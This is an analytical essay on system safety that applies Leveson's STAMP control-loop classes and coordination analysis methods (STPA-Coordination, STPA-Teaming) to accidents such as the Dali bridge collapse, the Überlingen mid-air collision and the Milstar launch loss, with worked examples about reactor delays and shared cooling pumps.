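Pilots can fail to carry out commands in ways similar to a faulty valve. According to FlightGlobal, about half of the pilots who received a TCAS command to climb or descend responded too weakly, not reaching the required vertical rate, and up to 22% did the opposite. The full report, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022), used recordings from core European airspace, so the figures may not hold elsewhere. Airbus gives a lower figure from a recent Eurocontrol study, in which pilots responded incorrectly in more than 40% of cases.

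Radar shows what an aircraft did but not why. A pilot may have missed the instruction, misunderstood it, or seen the other aircraft and decided the instruction was unnecessary. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation that carried out the study, acknowledged that it was "not well placed" to determine directly whether incorrect responses reduce safety. They presumably sometimes do, since TCAS relies on the pilot to move the aircraft. One remedy is to rely less on the human actuator. Airbus, for example, offers a function that links TCAS to the autopilot and flight director to help crews follow the advisories.

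An organisation can also be an actuator, and a command may then have to pass through several people. About a minute after the *Dali* first lost power, its senior pilot telephoned a dispatcher and asked for the bridge to be closed. The dispatcher called the duty officer of the Maryland Transportation Authority, who contacted police officers at both ends of the bridge. The officers had stopped all traffic 48 seconds before the ship hit the bridge. The sequence took 2 minutes and 22 seconds and depended partly on luck, because the officers were already there to control traffic around roadworks.

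But nobody warned the seven highway workers and the inspector on the bridge. When the duty officer asked about them, an officer replied that he would drive out to them once a colleague had relieved him. The NTSB found that if someone had warned the workers when the police received their instructions, they might have had time to drive to a part of the bridge that did not collapse. The police promptly carried out the order to stop traffic, but there was no quick way to send an order to the workers.

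The same kind of flaw can occur during design, years before an accident. Here the safety engineers are the controllers and the designers are the actuators, and even a thorough hazard analysis has little or no effect if the designers never receive the constraints it produced. Leveson also includes cases in which the designers receive the information but use it wrongly.

The false touchdown signal on the Mars Polar Lander comes close to this. Leveson and Thomas call such signals expected behaviour, but the software requirements did not mention them. The omission may have seemed harmless because the software was not supposed to be running when the legs unfolded. But the programmers had decided to start it early to spread the processor's workload. Different people apparently knew about the signals and the early start, but the requirements did not connect the two facts.

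Unlike most valves, a person can report being unable to carry out a command. On the *Dali*, the crew member at the anchor reported that the brake would not open. Such a report helps only if the people giving the orders have time to try something else.

### Three kinds of delay

A command that arrives intact can still take effect too late. Leveson distinguishes three kinds of delay, which require different abilities in the controller.

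*Dead time* is the interval between a command and the actuator's first response. A *time constant* describes how slowly the process changes after that. If a steady command would eventually change the temperature by K degrees, the change t minutes after the response begins is, in the simplest case,

K(1 − e^(−t/τ)),

where τ is the time constant. The process completes about 63% of the change after one time constant and 95% after three. *Feedback delay* is the time it takes for information about a change to reach the controller, for example because a sensor reports only at intervals.

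Dead time and time constants require a controller to predict when an action will be needed and start it beforehand. Feedback delay requires the controller to estimate when an earlier action has worked and when the resources used for it will be free again. Leveson takes this distinction from a 1992 paper by Brehmer. A fire chief who receives late reports has to judge whether a crew has already put out one fire and can go to the next. An operator who does not allow for feedback delay may see no effect from a cooling command, repeat it, and get twice the intended cooling.

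TCAS has to allow for all three delays. Its measurements are slightly old, the pilot takes time to react, which is dead time for the system, and the aircraft takes time to change its path.

If the delays are too long for feedback to work, a controller can use *feedforward*, which means acting on a known cause before its effect appears. For example, water must be flowing before catalyst enters the batch reactor. The computer does not wait for the temperature to rise, because adding catalyst is known to start a reaction.

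### How acceptable delays add up

Suppose that a fault makes a reactor's temperature rise by 2 °C a minute, and that the reactor becomes unsafe after a rise of 15 °C. A sensor takes a reading every 5 minutes, an operator needs 2 minutes to decide what to do, and the cooling valve needs 1 minute to respond. Each of them meets its own specification. If the rise begins just after a reading, the temperature increases by

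2 × (5 + 2 + 1) = 16 °C

before cooling starts, which is 1 °C too much.

Tests could miss this. If the fault begins at a random point between readings, the next reading comes 0 to 5 minutes later, and the temperature exceeds the limit only if the wait is longer than 4.5 minutes. That happens one time in ten, so ten independent tests would all pass about 35% of the time.

The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that the operator reacts to any rise, however small. If the operator waits for a reading at least 3 °C above normal, to avoid false alarms, the worst case becomes 19 °C. The calculation also assumes that cooling stops the rise immediately. If full cooling would eventually lower the temperature by 2 °C a minute, but the cooling builds up with a time constant of 3 minutes, the temperature continues to rise for about 2 minutes after the valve responds. This adds nearly 2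 °C to the original 16 °C.

With the original assumptions, the total delay must stay below 7.5 minutes. Either taking a reading every 4 minutes or making the decision in 1 minute would be enough, limiting the rise to 14 °C. But a separate specification for each part does not show which one should change. Somebody has to divide the time allowed for the whole loop between the sensor, the operator and the valve.

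The 2004 list mentions time lags in three different items, so this flaw has no single place in it. Although the command was correct and came too late, calling this an execution flaw would be misleading because the valve accounts for only one of the eight minutes.

### Why higher levels delegate

Delays are often longer at higher levels of a control structure. A regulator may need years to write or change a standard, and the technology may have changed by then. Leveson notes that organisations commonly respond by delegating responsibility to lower levels, which receive information sooner. When technology changes quickly, those levels may also have to adapt or add to the rules they receive.

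In the reactor example, replacing the operator's decision with an automatic response would reduce the worst case from 16 °C to 12 °C. The *Dali* lost time because its crew had set certain breakers to manual, so an electrician had to close them after the first blackout. In automatic mode, low-voltage power would have returned in 10 seconds instead of 58. The NTSB found that this would not have prevented either blackout, but would have given the crew more time to try to recover propulsion.

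The drawback of delegation is that a lower level usually has less information about the system. The *Dali*'s main engine shut down automatically because its cooling water pump had lost power. This quick, local response protected the engine but did not account for the bridge ahead. An engineer on board might have chosen to keep the engine running and risk damaging it. The NTSB found that the automatic shutdown arrangement endangered the ship, although it met the classification standards in force when the ship was built.

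Controllers at higher levels also lose detailed knowledge of what is happening below them. Leveson discusses a shift from "oversight", in which managers prescribe and supervise the work closely, to "insight", in which they set objectives and leave the methods to others. The reports on the losses of a Milstar satellite, the Mars Climate Orbiter and the Mars Polar Lander all list a poor transition from oversight to insight as a factor. To delegate safely, managers have to state explicitly which values should guide decisions, communicate them, evaluate how particular decisions affect them, and get feedback on the results. This takes time, so delegation speeds up urgent decisions partly by adding work elsewhere.

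### One level's actuator is another level's controller

Leveson points out that an actuator or controlled process may itself control something at a lower level, in which case it can have the same flaws as any other controller. How a flaw is classified therefore depends on where the analyst draws the boundaries of the control loop.

Leveson and Thomas describe an accident in which an aircraft landed on a very wet runway and its wheels hydroplaned. The pilots tried to use the thrust reversers, but the software did not recognise that the aircraft had landed and blocked the command. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway. The blocked command counts as a correct command that was not executed in the pilots' control loop, and as a wrong decision by a controller with a mistaken process model in the software's.

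The *Dali*'s second blackout can be described in at least three ways. The crew had been using a flushing pump to supply fuel to two generators. This pump was meant for maintenance and did not restart automatically after the first blackout, so the generators ran short of fuel. Synergy, the ship's operator, had not stopped its crews from using the pump this way.

| Controller | What it controlled | Flaw |
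|---|---|---|
| Pilots | The ship's course | Execution: equipment lost power |
| Engineering crew | The ship's electrical supply | Control algorithm: the usual procedure relied on an unsuitable pump |
| Synergy | The crew's practices | Missing control action: no instruction to stop using the pump |

The NTSB did not use these classes, but all three rows fit its findings. The rows are compatible because each describes a different control loop. An analyst should therefore name the controller and the process before classifying the flaw. Otherwise, two people who agree about what happened may disagree about the class.

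The choice of loop also affects the remedy. A missed advisory suggests linking TCAS to the autopilot if pilots are its actuators, but if they are controllers, it suggests investigating what they believed, how they had trained, and what else they were doing. Leveson and Thomas allow for both views. TCAS in some respects controls the pilots, because they must follow its advisories, but the pilots also choose settings that affect which advisories it gives.

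When the actuator is a person, an organisation or a computer, an execution flaw is often a controller flaw that the analyst has not yet examined. A broken part can also result from inadequate control in other loops. The wire that started the *Dali*'s first blackout had come loose because its label covered part of the metal-tipped connector and prevented it from going fully into its socket. The NTSB found that an infrared inspection might have revealed the fault. The loose wire was therefore the result of inadequate control in the loops that governed installation and inspection. An analyst who stopped at the wire could recommend little more than reconnecting it, whereas the NTSB also made recommendations to the shipbuilder and the manufacturer of the electrical components.

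## Boundary and overlap areas between controllers

Different people installed and inspected the *Dali*'s wiring, and either group could have caught the loose wire. Controllers often share responsibility for a hazard in this way. Even if each does its own job well, together they may leave a task undone or counteract each other's work.

In a *boundary area*, between two separately controlled processes, the typical failure is a missing action, because each controller thinks the task belongs to the other. Leveson attributes such failures to confusion over which control loop is in control at the time. In an *overlap area*, where controllers act on the same process or must cooperate on one function, the typical failure is a conflict, as when one operator opens a valve that another has just shut. Controllers in an overlap area may also leave something undone because each relies on the other, so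 it can be hard to tell from an accident which kind of area was involved.

Both controllers may fail to notice a gap while it lasts. If a factory's transport department leaves a repair to the maintenance department, transport sees the same broken equipment whether maintenance is handling the repair or doesn't know about it.

### Evidence from the steel industry

Leplat suggested that accidents are most likely in boundary and overlap areas, and gave the example of an iron and steel plant that had frequent accidents where the blast furnace department met the transport department. A signal that showed transport workers the state of the furnace stopped working, and it stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to fix it. Both may have thought this reasonable, since the signal concerned one department's furnace but only the other department's workers relied on it. An investigator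 would probably notice the missing feedback to the transport workers first, and would find the coordination flaw only by asking why nobody had restored it.

The evidence for overlap areas comes from a study of the steel industry, in which 67% of technical incidents with material damage occurred in areas of "co-activity", although these made up only a small percentage of all activity areas. Leveson attributed the study to Leplat in 2004, while the 2011 book describes it as a study that Leplat cites. Neither source gives the percentage of activity areas that involved co-activity.

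The figure may come from research that the European Coal and Steel Community sponsored in the 1960s. The Community's *Recherche communautaire sur la sécurité dans les charbonnages* (1969), which covers the mining half of that programme, lists Leplat and the psychologist J. M. Faverge among the scientists who proposed to take part. In the steel half, the Belgian team studied blast furnaces and the French team studied transport, the same two departments as in Leplat's example. These links are suggestive but do not establish where the example or the figure originated. If the figure does come from this pilot programme, it rests on a small and unrepresentative sample. Only five steel companies were included, and their managers often expressed wishes about which units the researchers should study.

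Whatever its origin, the figure cannot show how much riskier co-activity is without data on exposure, meaning how much work people did in each kind of area. If co-activity accounts for a fraction e of all exposure, the incident rate there, relative to the rate elsewhere, is

(0.67 / e) ÷ (0.33 / (1 − e)).

With e at 10%, the rate is about 18 times as high. But a percentage of activity areas counts a busy loading bay and a quiet storeroom equally. If the co-activity areas were 10% of the places but accounted for half the hours worked, the rate would be only about twice as high. If they accounted for two thirds, there would be almost no difference.

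A fair comparison would need similar work with and without co-activity, not just hours, because places where several teams meet may also have more moving vehicles or hot metal. Leplat and Rasmussen (1984), in *Analysis of Human Errors in Industrial Incidents and Accidents*, make a related complaint that routine accident reports contain little about working conditions or the normal routines that preceded the accident. They want analysts to relate such reports to what happens when the work goes well.

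It is also doubtful that "co-activity" meant the same as overlap. De Keyser (1975), in *Research, Training and Practical Measures in the Area of Safety Promotion*, uses the word for groups with different aims, habits and tools that have to work side by side, such as maintenance staff working at someone else's operating station. These groups can get in each other's way without controlling the same process, so some of the 67% may have been only congestion.

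Boundaries can even improve safety. Eydieux, Journe and Tillement studied heavy handling operations at two firms in the nuclear industry, including the less visible work around the prestigious tasks. They concluded that this boundary work made operatives and supervisors more vigilant and strengthened overall reliability. One possible explanation is that people at these firms were doing the boundary work that nobody did in the steelworks. Leplat's claim is therefore a good guide to where an investigator should look, but it does not establish a general accident rate for shared work.

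### Distance from a common manager

Leveson reports that Faverge related trouble between departments to the number of management levels separating their workers from a common manager. As the number of levels grows, communication becomes harder, and uncertainty and risk increase. In the steelworks, two workers with the same foreman could have asked the foreman who should repair the signal. If their nearest common superior was the plant's director, the question had to pass up through several people with more urgent concerns, and the answer had to come back down.

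Researchers quantified the idea in a 1971 study of a monorail that served coal faces. As De Keyser explains, they measured the distance between people who worked together on the installation by counting the links between them on the organisation chart. Two people with the same immediate boss are at a distance of 2, one link up and one link down. In the worked example, two motor supervisors are at a distance of 8, so their nearest common manager would be four levels up if both branches were equally long. The researchers could average these distances to compare one layout of the monorail with another.

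Organizational distance can hinder coordination more than physical distance. De Keyser describes a detergent factory where two successive workplaces depended closely on each other and were only a few dozen metres apart. Their operators exchanged no information because they belonged to different parts of the hierarchy and each kept to their own zone.

Counting links is easy, but it does not show that accidents increase with the count, and some dangerous situations score very low. De Keyser discusses a training film in which twenty trainees assemble scaffolding on a cramped platform, each working in a separate corner, until one stumbles while carrying beams and falls off. The distance between any two trainees is 2. De Keyser says a useful index for the platform would have to include the available space and the number of people and tasks.

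### Tests and radar tracks that nobody covered

The United States lost a Milstar military satellite in 1999 because of a typing error on a load tape, which supplied numbers that the Titan/Centaur launch vehicle's software used to work out how to turn the vehicle. Several groups were involved in testing and assurance, but none tested the software with the actual tape. Each assumed that another group was doing so. Leveson adds that system engineering and mission assurance, which might have connected the groups, were missing or ineffective, and that the groups' common manager was quite distant from them.

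This case also fits the class of mistaken process models, because each group had a false belief about the testing. The 2011 book uses it to illustrate both classes. But correcting those beliefs would have saved the satellite only if one of the groups had then agreed to run the test.

The Black Hawk shootdown, which killed all 26 people aboard the two helicopters, involved several boundaries. An Army base controlled the helicopters' flights, while an Air Force base controlled everything else in the airspace over northern Iraq. The two bases communicated poorly, and their common commander was far above both in the chain of command. The helicopters normally flew only near the edges of the no-fly zone, where the procedures for handling aircraft were ill defined.

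In another misunderstanding among the people watching the radar, the surveillance officer thought the job was to identify and track aircraft only south of the 36th parallel, the zone's southern limit. The controller for the area north of the parallel acted on the belief that the officer was tracking aircraft there too. Leveson gives this as an example of an overlap, but only the controller thought their responsibilities overlapped. The officer saw the parallel as a boundary, and a task was left undone, as is typical at a boundary.

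The border was very clear because it was a line of latitude, but the two controllers disagreed about which duties passed from one to the other there. A map that shows who controls each area may therefore not show who performs each task in it, which is what people most need to know.

Coordination was one of many problems in the shootdown. Investigators found 130 factors, and dividing the radar work better might not have prevented it.

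### One mode that depended on two pilots

In 1990 an Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore, in India. Each pilot had a flight director, which displays guidance on how to steer the aircraft. One pilot switched off a flight director during the approach and assumed that the copilot would do the same. With both off, the aircraft would have been in *speed* mode, in which the autothrottle controls the airspeed, as recommended for an approach. But the copilot's flight director was still on, so when the crew selected a lower altitude, the aircraft went into *open descent* mode, in which the engines idle. Leveson says this eventually contributed to the crash.

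The mode depended on the combination of settings, so neither pilot could infer it from one switch. The first pilot's action was correct only if the copilot did the same. The two pilots sat next to each other and one was in command, so the distance Faverge describes does not explain this accident.

Leveson lists a very similar case under mistaken process models, in which a pilot believes the aircraft is in speed mode when the computer has changed to open descent. Classifying the case this way suggests displaying the mode more clearly, while classifying it as a coordination failure also draws attention to a design that requires two people to act for one function to work.

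### Two sets of instructions over Überlingen

The pilots at Bangalore failed to combine their actions. In the collision near Überlingen, in southern Germany, two controllers gave incompatible instructions. *An Extension of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Harris and Li, 2010) describes the accident using the official report by the BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau.

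On 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter were on converging courses at about 36,000 feet. A Skyguide air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the conflict less than a minute before the collision and instructed the Tupolev to descend. Shortly afterwards TCAS, the collision-avoidance system carried by both aircraft, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's captain followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

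The 2011 book says the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller. The controller gave the Boeing no instruction, so for its crew, following the controller would have meant staying level.

| | Boeing descends (TCAS) | Boeing stays level (controller) |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev climbs (TCAS)** | Aircraft separate | Aircraft separate |
| **Tupolev descends (controller)** | Both descend and collide | Aircraft probably separate |

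The "probably" is there because the BFU found that the controller's instruction came too late to ensure the prescribed separation. But that separation includes a large margin, so the aircraft could have come closer than the rules allowed without colliding.

International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) procedures already gave TCAS precedence over the controller. But the BFU found that the regulations and instructions about TCAS, from ICAO down to the manufacturer and the airlines, were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". The Tupolev's crew had attended lectures on TCAS and seen the equipment in the cockpit, but they had never practised responding to it in a simulator. The first officer questioned the descent twice, but not forcefully enough to change the captain's mind.

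The controller did not know what TCAS had instructed either crew to do. The Boeing's crew could not report their descent because the controller was talking to the Tupolev, repeating the instruction to descend. In the same message, the controller wrongly placed the Boeing at the Tupolev's 2 o'clock (ahead and to the right) when it was at 10 o'clock (ahead and to the left). The controller then turned back to a delayed Airbus that was approaching Friedrichshafen.

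One controller was doing all this from two workstations because a second was resting in another room. This was against the regulations, but Skyguide's management had tolerated it for years. Technicians were also updating the control centre's equipment that night. The visual warning of conflicts was off, the main telephone lines were out of service, and the backup line was faulty, so controllers in the neighbouring Karlsruhe centre could not telephone a warning. An audible alert sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the Zurich centre heard it.

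### Tracing flaws from one organisation to another

Harris and Li wanted to extend HFACS, a widely used system for classifying human errors in accidents. HFACS has four levels, which run from organisational influences through unsafe supervision and the preconditions for unsafe acts down to the unsafe acts themselves. It grew out of US naval aviation, and it assumes that influences from outside an organisation enter at the top. Harris and Li argue that this suits an air force, which runs its own airfields and air traffic control, better than an airline that depends on other organisations for both. (The Black Hawk case shows that armed forces can have troublesome internal borders too.)

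Harris and Li's extended version, HFACS-X, gives each organisation its own four-level analysis. An error leaves an organisation through an unsafe act by an operator and can enter another at any level. Harris and Li then use the categories from Leveson's 2004 list to describe what went wrong on each link, within and between organisations. The table gives some of their results for Überlingen.

| Link | What went wrong | STAMP category |
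|---|---|---|
| Zurich controller to Tupolev crew | Late instruction and wrong position | Inadequate control action, then inadequate execution |
| Karlsruhe to Zurich | No working telephone line | Missing feedback (communication flaw) |
| Boeing crew to Zurich | Could not report the descent | Missing feedback (communication flaw) |
| ICAO and Russian authorities to Bashkirian Airlines | Conflicting rules | Inadequate control action (inconsistent process model) |
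| Skyguide management to its controllers | Tolerated one controller at night | Inadequate control action (process does not enforce constraints) |
| Bashkirian Airlines to its crew | Little practical TCAS training | Inadequate execution (communication flaw) |

This analysis supports the criticism of HFACS. The Zurich controller's error directly affected what the Tupolev's crew knew about the traffic, bypassing the airline's management. The conflicting rules affected Bashkirian's training, which HFACS places under supervision. An analysis of either organisation alone would have missed much of the accident.

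The row on conflicting rules is the least convincing. Harris and Li say that Russian rules required the left-hand aircraft of a converging pair to descend and the right-hand one to climb, and they treat the Tupolev as the left-hand aircraft. But if the Boeing was at the Tupolev's 10 o'clock, the Tupolev was on the right, and the Russian rule, like TCAS, would have required it to climb. The rule supports the captain's decision only if the Boeing was where the controller wrongly said it was.

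Harris and Li reproduce the item on inadequate coordination from Leveson's list but never apply it when discussing the accident, although two controllers giving one aircraft opposite instructions is a very clear example. The method may be partly responsible, because it labels each link between organisations separately and so turns a coordination problem into a set of communication problems. In this accident, the conflict was between two commands that reached the same cockpit by different links, one of them from a machine.

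HFACS-X would also be hard to apply to the steelworks signal. If errors can leave an organisation only through an operator's unsafe act, the analyst has to find such an act, but both departments only waited.

### Remedies and how they can fail

Harris and Li distinguish between hard constraints, which physically prevent an action, firm constraints such as rules and contracts, and soft constraints such as social norms. They argue that constraints in an open system, such as civil aviation, can be firm at best. Inside one cockpit, engineers can sometimes impose hard constraints. A single switch for both flight directors would have prevented the mismatch at Bangalore, but pilots could then no longer turn off a faulty one and keep the other. Most remedies for unclear authority, however, are rules, which people can misunderstand or ignore.

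The simplest remedy is to name one owner for each task, including tasks that fall between departments. If the Milstar programme had kept a list of tests and their owners, somebody might have noticed that the test with the actual tape had no owner, provided that the test was on the list. Analysts have since developed formal methods for finding tasks missing from such a list. An owner also needs the authority and time to act. The Zurich controller was clearly responsible for the airspace but had two workstations to run. Naming an owner can also encourage everyone else to stop checking.

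When two controllers must both be able to act, a priority rule can determine whose command counts. The content of the rule at Überlingen was right, since following TCAS would have separated the aircraft. Clearer documents might have helped the Tupolev's captain, but the crew also needed practice, and the controller needed to know that the rule had taken effect. A priority rule can make matters worse if only some people follow it. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, but if they had ignored it as the Tupolev's captain did, the aircraft would probably have missed each other. The European radar data on pilots' responses to TCAS show that consistent compliance is hard to achieve even with a well-known rule.

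Handover protocols specify when control passes from one person or machine to another, but they can fail when a message is lost. Suppose one controller hands a task to another by radio. If the first gives up control as soon as the message is sent, and the message is lost, neither is in control. If the first keeps control until the second acknowledges, and the acknowledgement is lost, both are in control. Designers can choose the less dangerous of these failures, but they cannot rule out both if messages can be lost.

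Both boundary and overlap problems arose in Zurich. Under the ICAO procedures, a TCAS instruction relieved the controller of responsibility for separating the aircraft until the conflict was over. The controller never received the report of the TCAS instruction and so kept giving instructions. Meanwhile, faulty telephones made it difficult to hand the Airbus over to Friedrichshafen. The delay from the failed handover took up attention that the other two aircraft needed, which contributed to the accident.

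Giving controllers a shared picture of the process reduces their dependence on such messages. If the Zurich controller's screen had displayed the TCAS instructions, the controller might not have repeated the order to descend. But the controller would still have had to look at the screen while dealing with the Airbus. An error in a shared picture also reaches everyone at once, and the picture may not show who should act. De Keyser doubts that more channels are enough when a strict social division of work discourages people from using them, as in the detergent factory, where the operators could have walked over to each other at any time.

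Faverge's idea suggests another remedy: putting the common manager closer to the departments involved. A single head of blast furnaces and transport could have settled the question of the signal quickly. But reorganising also creates new boundaries, because the combined department still has to deal with maintenance, purchasing and the rest of the plant. Some controllers also have no common manager. ICAO wrote procedures that concerned both Skyguide and Bashkirian Airlines, but it managed neither.

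A common manager may also be close by and do nothing. Skyguide's management was responsible for both the controller on duty and the one who was resting, and knew about the practice. People inside an organisation can also overlook problems that are obvious to others. The instructors and trainees who made the scaffolding film at a Belgian training centre attributed the fall to clumsiness or the lack of a helmet with a chin-strap. None of them mentioned that so many people were working separately on one small platform. De Keyser reports that audiences at the centre also left this out at every screening, while audiences elsewhere never did. A manager from the centre would quite possibly have missed it too, so an organisation that moves its managers closer to a boundary may still need an outsider to examine that boundary.

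## Methods for finding coordination flaws before an accident

An outsider who examines a boundary between controllers before an accident needs a way to find problems that checking each controller in turn can miss. Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps, each with its own computer, and either pump alone can cool it. Running both at once overloads their shared power supply, which cuts out and stops them both. Each pump can be on or off, so there are four combinations.

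| Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves pump off | Leaves pump off | Unsafe: no cooling |
| Runs pump | Leaves pump off | Safe |
| Leaves pump off | Runs pump | Safe |
| Runs pump | Runs pump | Unsafe: the supply cuts out |

Whether it is safe to run a pump or leave it off depends on the other pump. Each computer may leave its pump off only if the other pump is running, so an engineer might give both computers the rule "start your pump if the other one is off". The rule is correct for either computer alone. But if both pumps are off, both computers detect this, start their pumps together and overload the power supply, then do the same when the power returns.

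This design could pass a formal check of each computer on its own. Leveson's *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security* presents a check from Thomas's work that requires a controller to be able to avoid the hazard in every context. If giving a command is hazardous in some context, withholding it there must not also be hazardous. Computer 1 passes because it has one safe choice when pump 2 is on and another when pump 2 is off, and computer 2 passes for the same reason. The hazard arises only because the two computers choose at the same moment.

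Ordinary STPA can describe coordination problems, because an unsafe control action includes a context and the context can include another controller. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, give an example that required no extension of STPA. Software proposes plans for a fleet of drones, and an operator approves them. The operator may approve a plan too late to be useful because the software updates its plans so often that the operator is always reviewing a new one.

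But somebody has to think of the relevant context. Ordinary STPA also splits the problem into separate entries. The two unsafe rows in the pump table become four unsafe control actions, because each row is recorded once for each computer, and each action leads to a constraint on one computer. The designers need a constraint that exactly one pump must run, and none of these four is that constraint.

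### Johnson's extensions of STPA and CAST

Johnson's 2017 MIT doctoral thesis, *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*, supervised by Leveson, proposed two methods for analyzing coordination. STPA-Coordination adds steps to STPA for working out how coordination can lead to unsafe control. CAST-Coordination does the same for accident investigation. Johnson argued that both were needed because safety depends partly on coordination whenever decision-makers depend on each other, and existing methods gave analysts little guidance on how to examine it.

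Leveson, summarising Johnson's theory, describes coordination as interaction that benefits both sides, unlike one controller commanding another. Organisational, temporal, reciprocal or shared-resource conditions can create a need for coordination. The pumps' common power supply is a shared resource. A temporal condition would exist if one pump had to stop before the other started, and a reciprocal one if each computer's choice depended on the other's. An organisational condition might arise if two departments looked after the pumps.

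Johnson's guidance for analysts consists of four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements of coordination. The elements include authority, communication, predictability and common understanding, and the two pump computers could lack any of these. Perhaps nobody has decided which computer goes first (authority), or neither computer reports what it is about to do (communication). The computers may start their pumps in no fixed order, so neither can predict what the other will do (predictability). They may also define "off" differently, for example if one counts a pump that is still building up speed as off and the other counts it as on (common understanding).

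Organisational researchers use similar concepts. *Relational Coordination at Work* lists common understanding, accountability (determining who is responsible for which task) and predictability (determining where and when parts of a task are likely to occur). *Toward an Interdisciplinary Theory of Coordination* treats communication as only one of several processes, which also include group decision-making and the perception of common objects.

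Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML*, stress that coordination differs from communication. If each pump computer sends the other an accurate message that its pump is off, both pumps will still start. A rule that computer 2 must wait 30 seconds before starting its pump would usually prevent this without messages, as long as computer 2 can detect whether pump 1 is running.

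### Drones in shared airspace and the Patriot shoot-downs

Johnson tested STPA-Coordination on plans to bring uncrewed aircraft into military and civil flight operations, and compared the results with an official functional hazard analysis and the requirements for the system. A functional hazard analysis rates the effect of losing each of a system's functions. In an example that Leveson takes from an aviation standard, losing the ability to slow down while taxiing is rated "major" if the crew has no warning, because the aircraft may hit a terminal or a vehicle. If the crew is warned, the loss is rated as having no safety effect, because they can steer clear of obstacles and call for a tug.

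This format works well for the loss of a single function, but it has no obvious row for a case where a drone operator and an air traffic controller each expect the other to keep two aircraft apart. Johnson found that STPA-Coordination gave additional insight into hazardous coordination scenarios and led to additional recommendations.

That is believable, but it does not show how much the extension contributed. Ordinary STPA already produces constraints on how components interact, such as Leveson's example that automatic braking must not apply the wheel brakes while the engines are pushing the aircraft forwards, so it might have found many of the same scenarios. Measuring the value of the extra steps would require comparing STPA-Coordination with ordinary STPA on the same system.

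In the other case study, Johnson applied CAST-Coordination to a 2003 friendly-fire accident in Iraq involving the Patriot, a US surface-to-air missile system. Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft during that war. FlightGlobal reported that they destroyed a British Tornado on 22 March, killing its crew of two, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. In another incident, a US F-16 fired on a Patriot radar after the system had targeted the aircraft.

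Such an analysis has to add to the official findings on the Tornado. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators concluded that the aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had failed. The Patriot crew fired in perceived self-defence and followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement. The Register (2004) reported that a British board of inquiry also blamed the "wide classification criteria" that the Patriot used to recognise anti-radiation missiles. The minister who presented the board's findings said that no single cause was to blame.

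These findings concern the equipment and the rules the crew followed. An analyst looking for coordination flaws would also ask how the people directing the aircraft and the people firing the missiles were supposed to learn each other's plans, and who had the authority to stop an engagement. If a crew can follow its procedures and still shoot down a friendly aircraft, it makes sense to examine the organisations that wrote those procedures and how they worked together.

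Johnson reports that CAST-Coordination improved on the official investigation reports in identifying what influenced the accident and in generating recommendations. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the official investigators, because a later analyst can start from what they established. It also doesn't separate any advantage of STAMP over other approaches from any advantage of CAST-Coordination over ordinary CAST. McCarthy analysed the Tornado accident using STAMP in another MIT thesis. Comparing that analysis with a coordination analysis of the same accident would better show what the extra steps contribute.

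### Kopeikin's search for unsafe combinations

Johnson's methods rely on analysts to ask good questions about coordination. Kopeikin's 2024 thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, presents a more mechanical method called STPA-Teaming. Analysts list combinations of control actions by several controllers and look for the unsafe ones.

Kopeikin was interested in new aviation systems that imitate human teams, such as crewed aircraft that fly with uncrewed ones. In most existing systems, a person sets a goal for an automated controller, supervises it and intervenes if necessary. Members of a human team also swap roles, help each other and take over each other's work. Kopeikin and colleagues classify the structure of such interactions along seven dimensions. In the pump example, the two computers are both machines, are peers, cooperate and have roles fixed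 in advance. An analyst would also have to find out how they are connected and whether they exchange messages, observe each other or only predict what the other will do. The last dimension is whether the computers were designed in the same project or "meet in the field".

STPA-Teaming also has a list of nine dynamics, which describe what controllers do together. Roughly, they are:

| Dynamic | What happens |
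|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | Controllers keep their models of the situation consistent |
| Lateral coordination | Controllers arrange their actions directly with each other |
| Mutually closing control loops | One controller supplies part of another's loop, such as its feedback |
| Shared authority | More than one controller has authority over the same process |
| Transfer of authority | One controller hands a task to another |
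| Dynamic authority | What a controller may do changes during operation |
| Dynamic hierarchy | Who supervises whom changes |
| Dynamic membership | Controllers join or leave the team |
| Dynamic connectivity | The links between controllers or processes change |

Kopeikin and colleagues used this framework to classify 101 interactions described in the aerospace literature. Systems not yet in service had more complex interactions than those already in service, although the researchers warn that their sample does not represent all systems. If the pattern is real, experience with existing aircraft will be of limited use in assessing the new designs, and engineers will depend more on analysis.

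Analysts next look for unsafe combinations of commands. For two controllers that can each give the same two commands, Kopeikin and colleagues list every combination of giving and withholding them, from neither controller giving either command to both giving both. Analysts then ask in what context, if any, each combination would be hazardous. Leaving both pumps off, for example, is unsafe during a reaction but harmless when the reactor is empty. The search can reveal gaps, where no controller acts, and overlaps, where too many do. It also covers transfers and mismatches of authority.

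Transfers need a separate list, because a change between two safe combinations can itself be unsafe. Suppose the operators switch from pump 1 to pump 2, so that exactly one pump runs both before and after the change. If pump 2 starts before pump 1 stops, the two pumps overload the supply, and if it starts much later, the reactor overheats. Kopeikin and colleagues therefore also compare the start or end of one controller's action with the start or end of the other's, which gives eight possible orders when each controller has one action. If the reactor can go without cooling for 20 seconds, the resulting constraint is that pump 2 must start within the 20 seconds after pump 1 stops.

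Analysts then explain how each unsafe combination could occur. They first consider what each controller might be doing internally, then the nine dynamics, and finally the other parts of the control loop, which they treat much as in ordinary STPA. If both pumps start, the internal explanation is that each computer followed its rule. The explanation from the dynamics is that the two computers shared authority over the cooling and had no way of deciding which should act. A faulty sensor that shows a running pump as off would come under the other parts of the loop.

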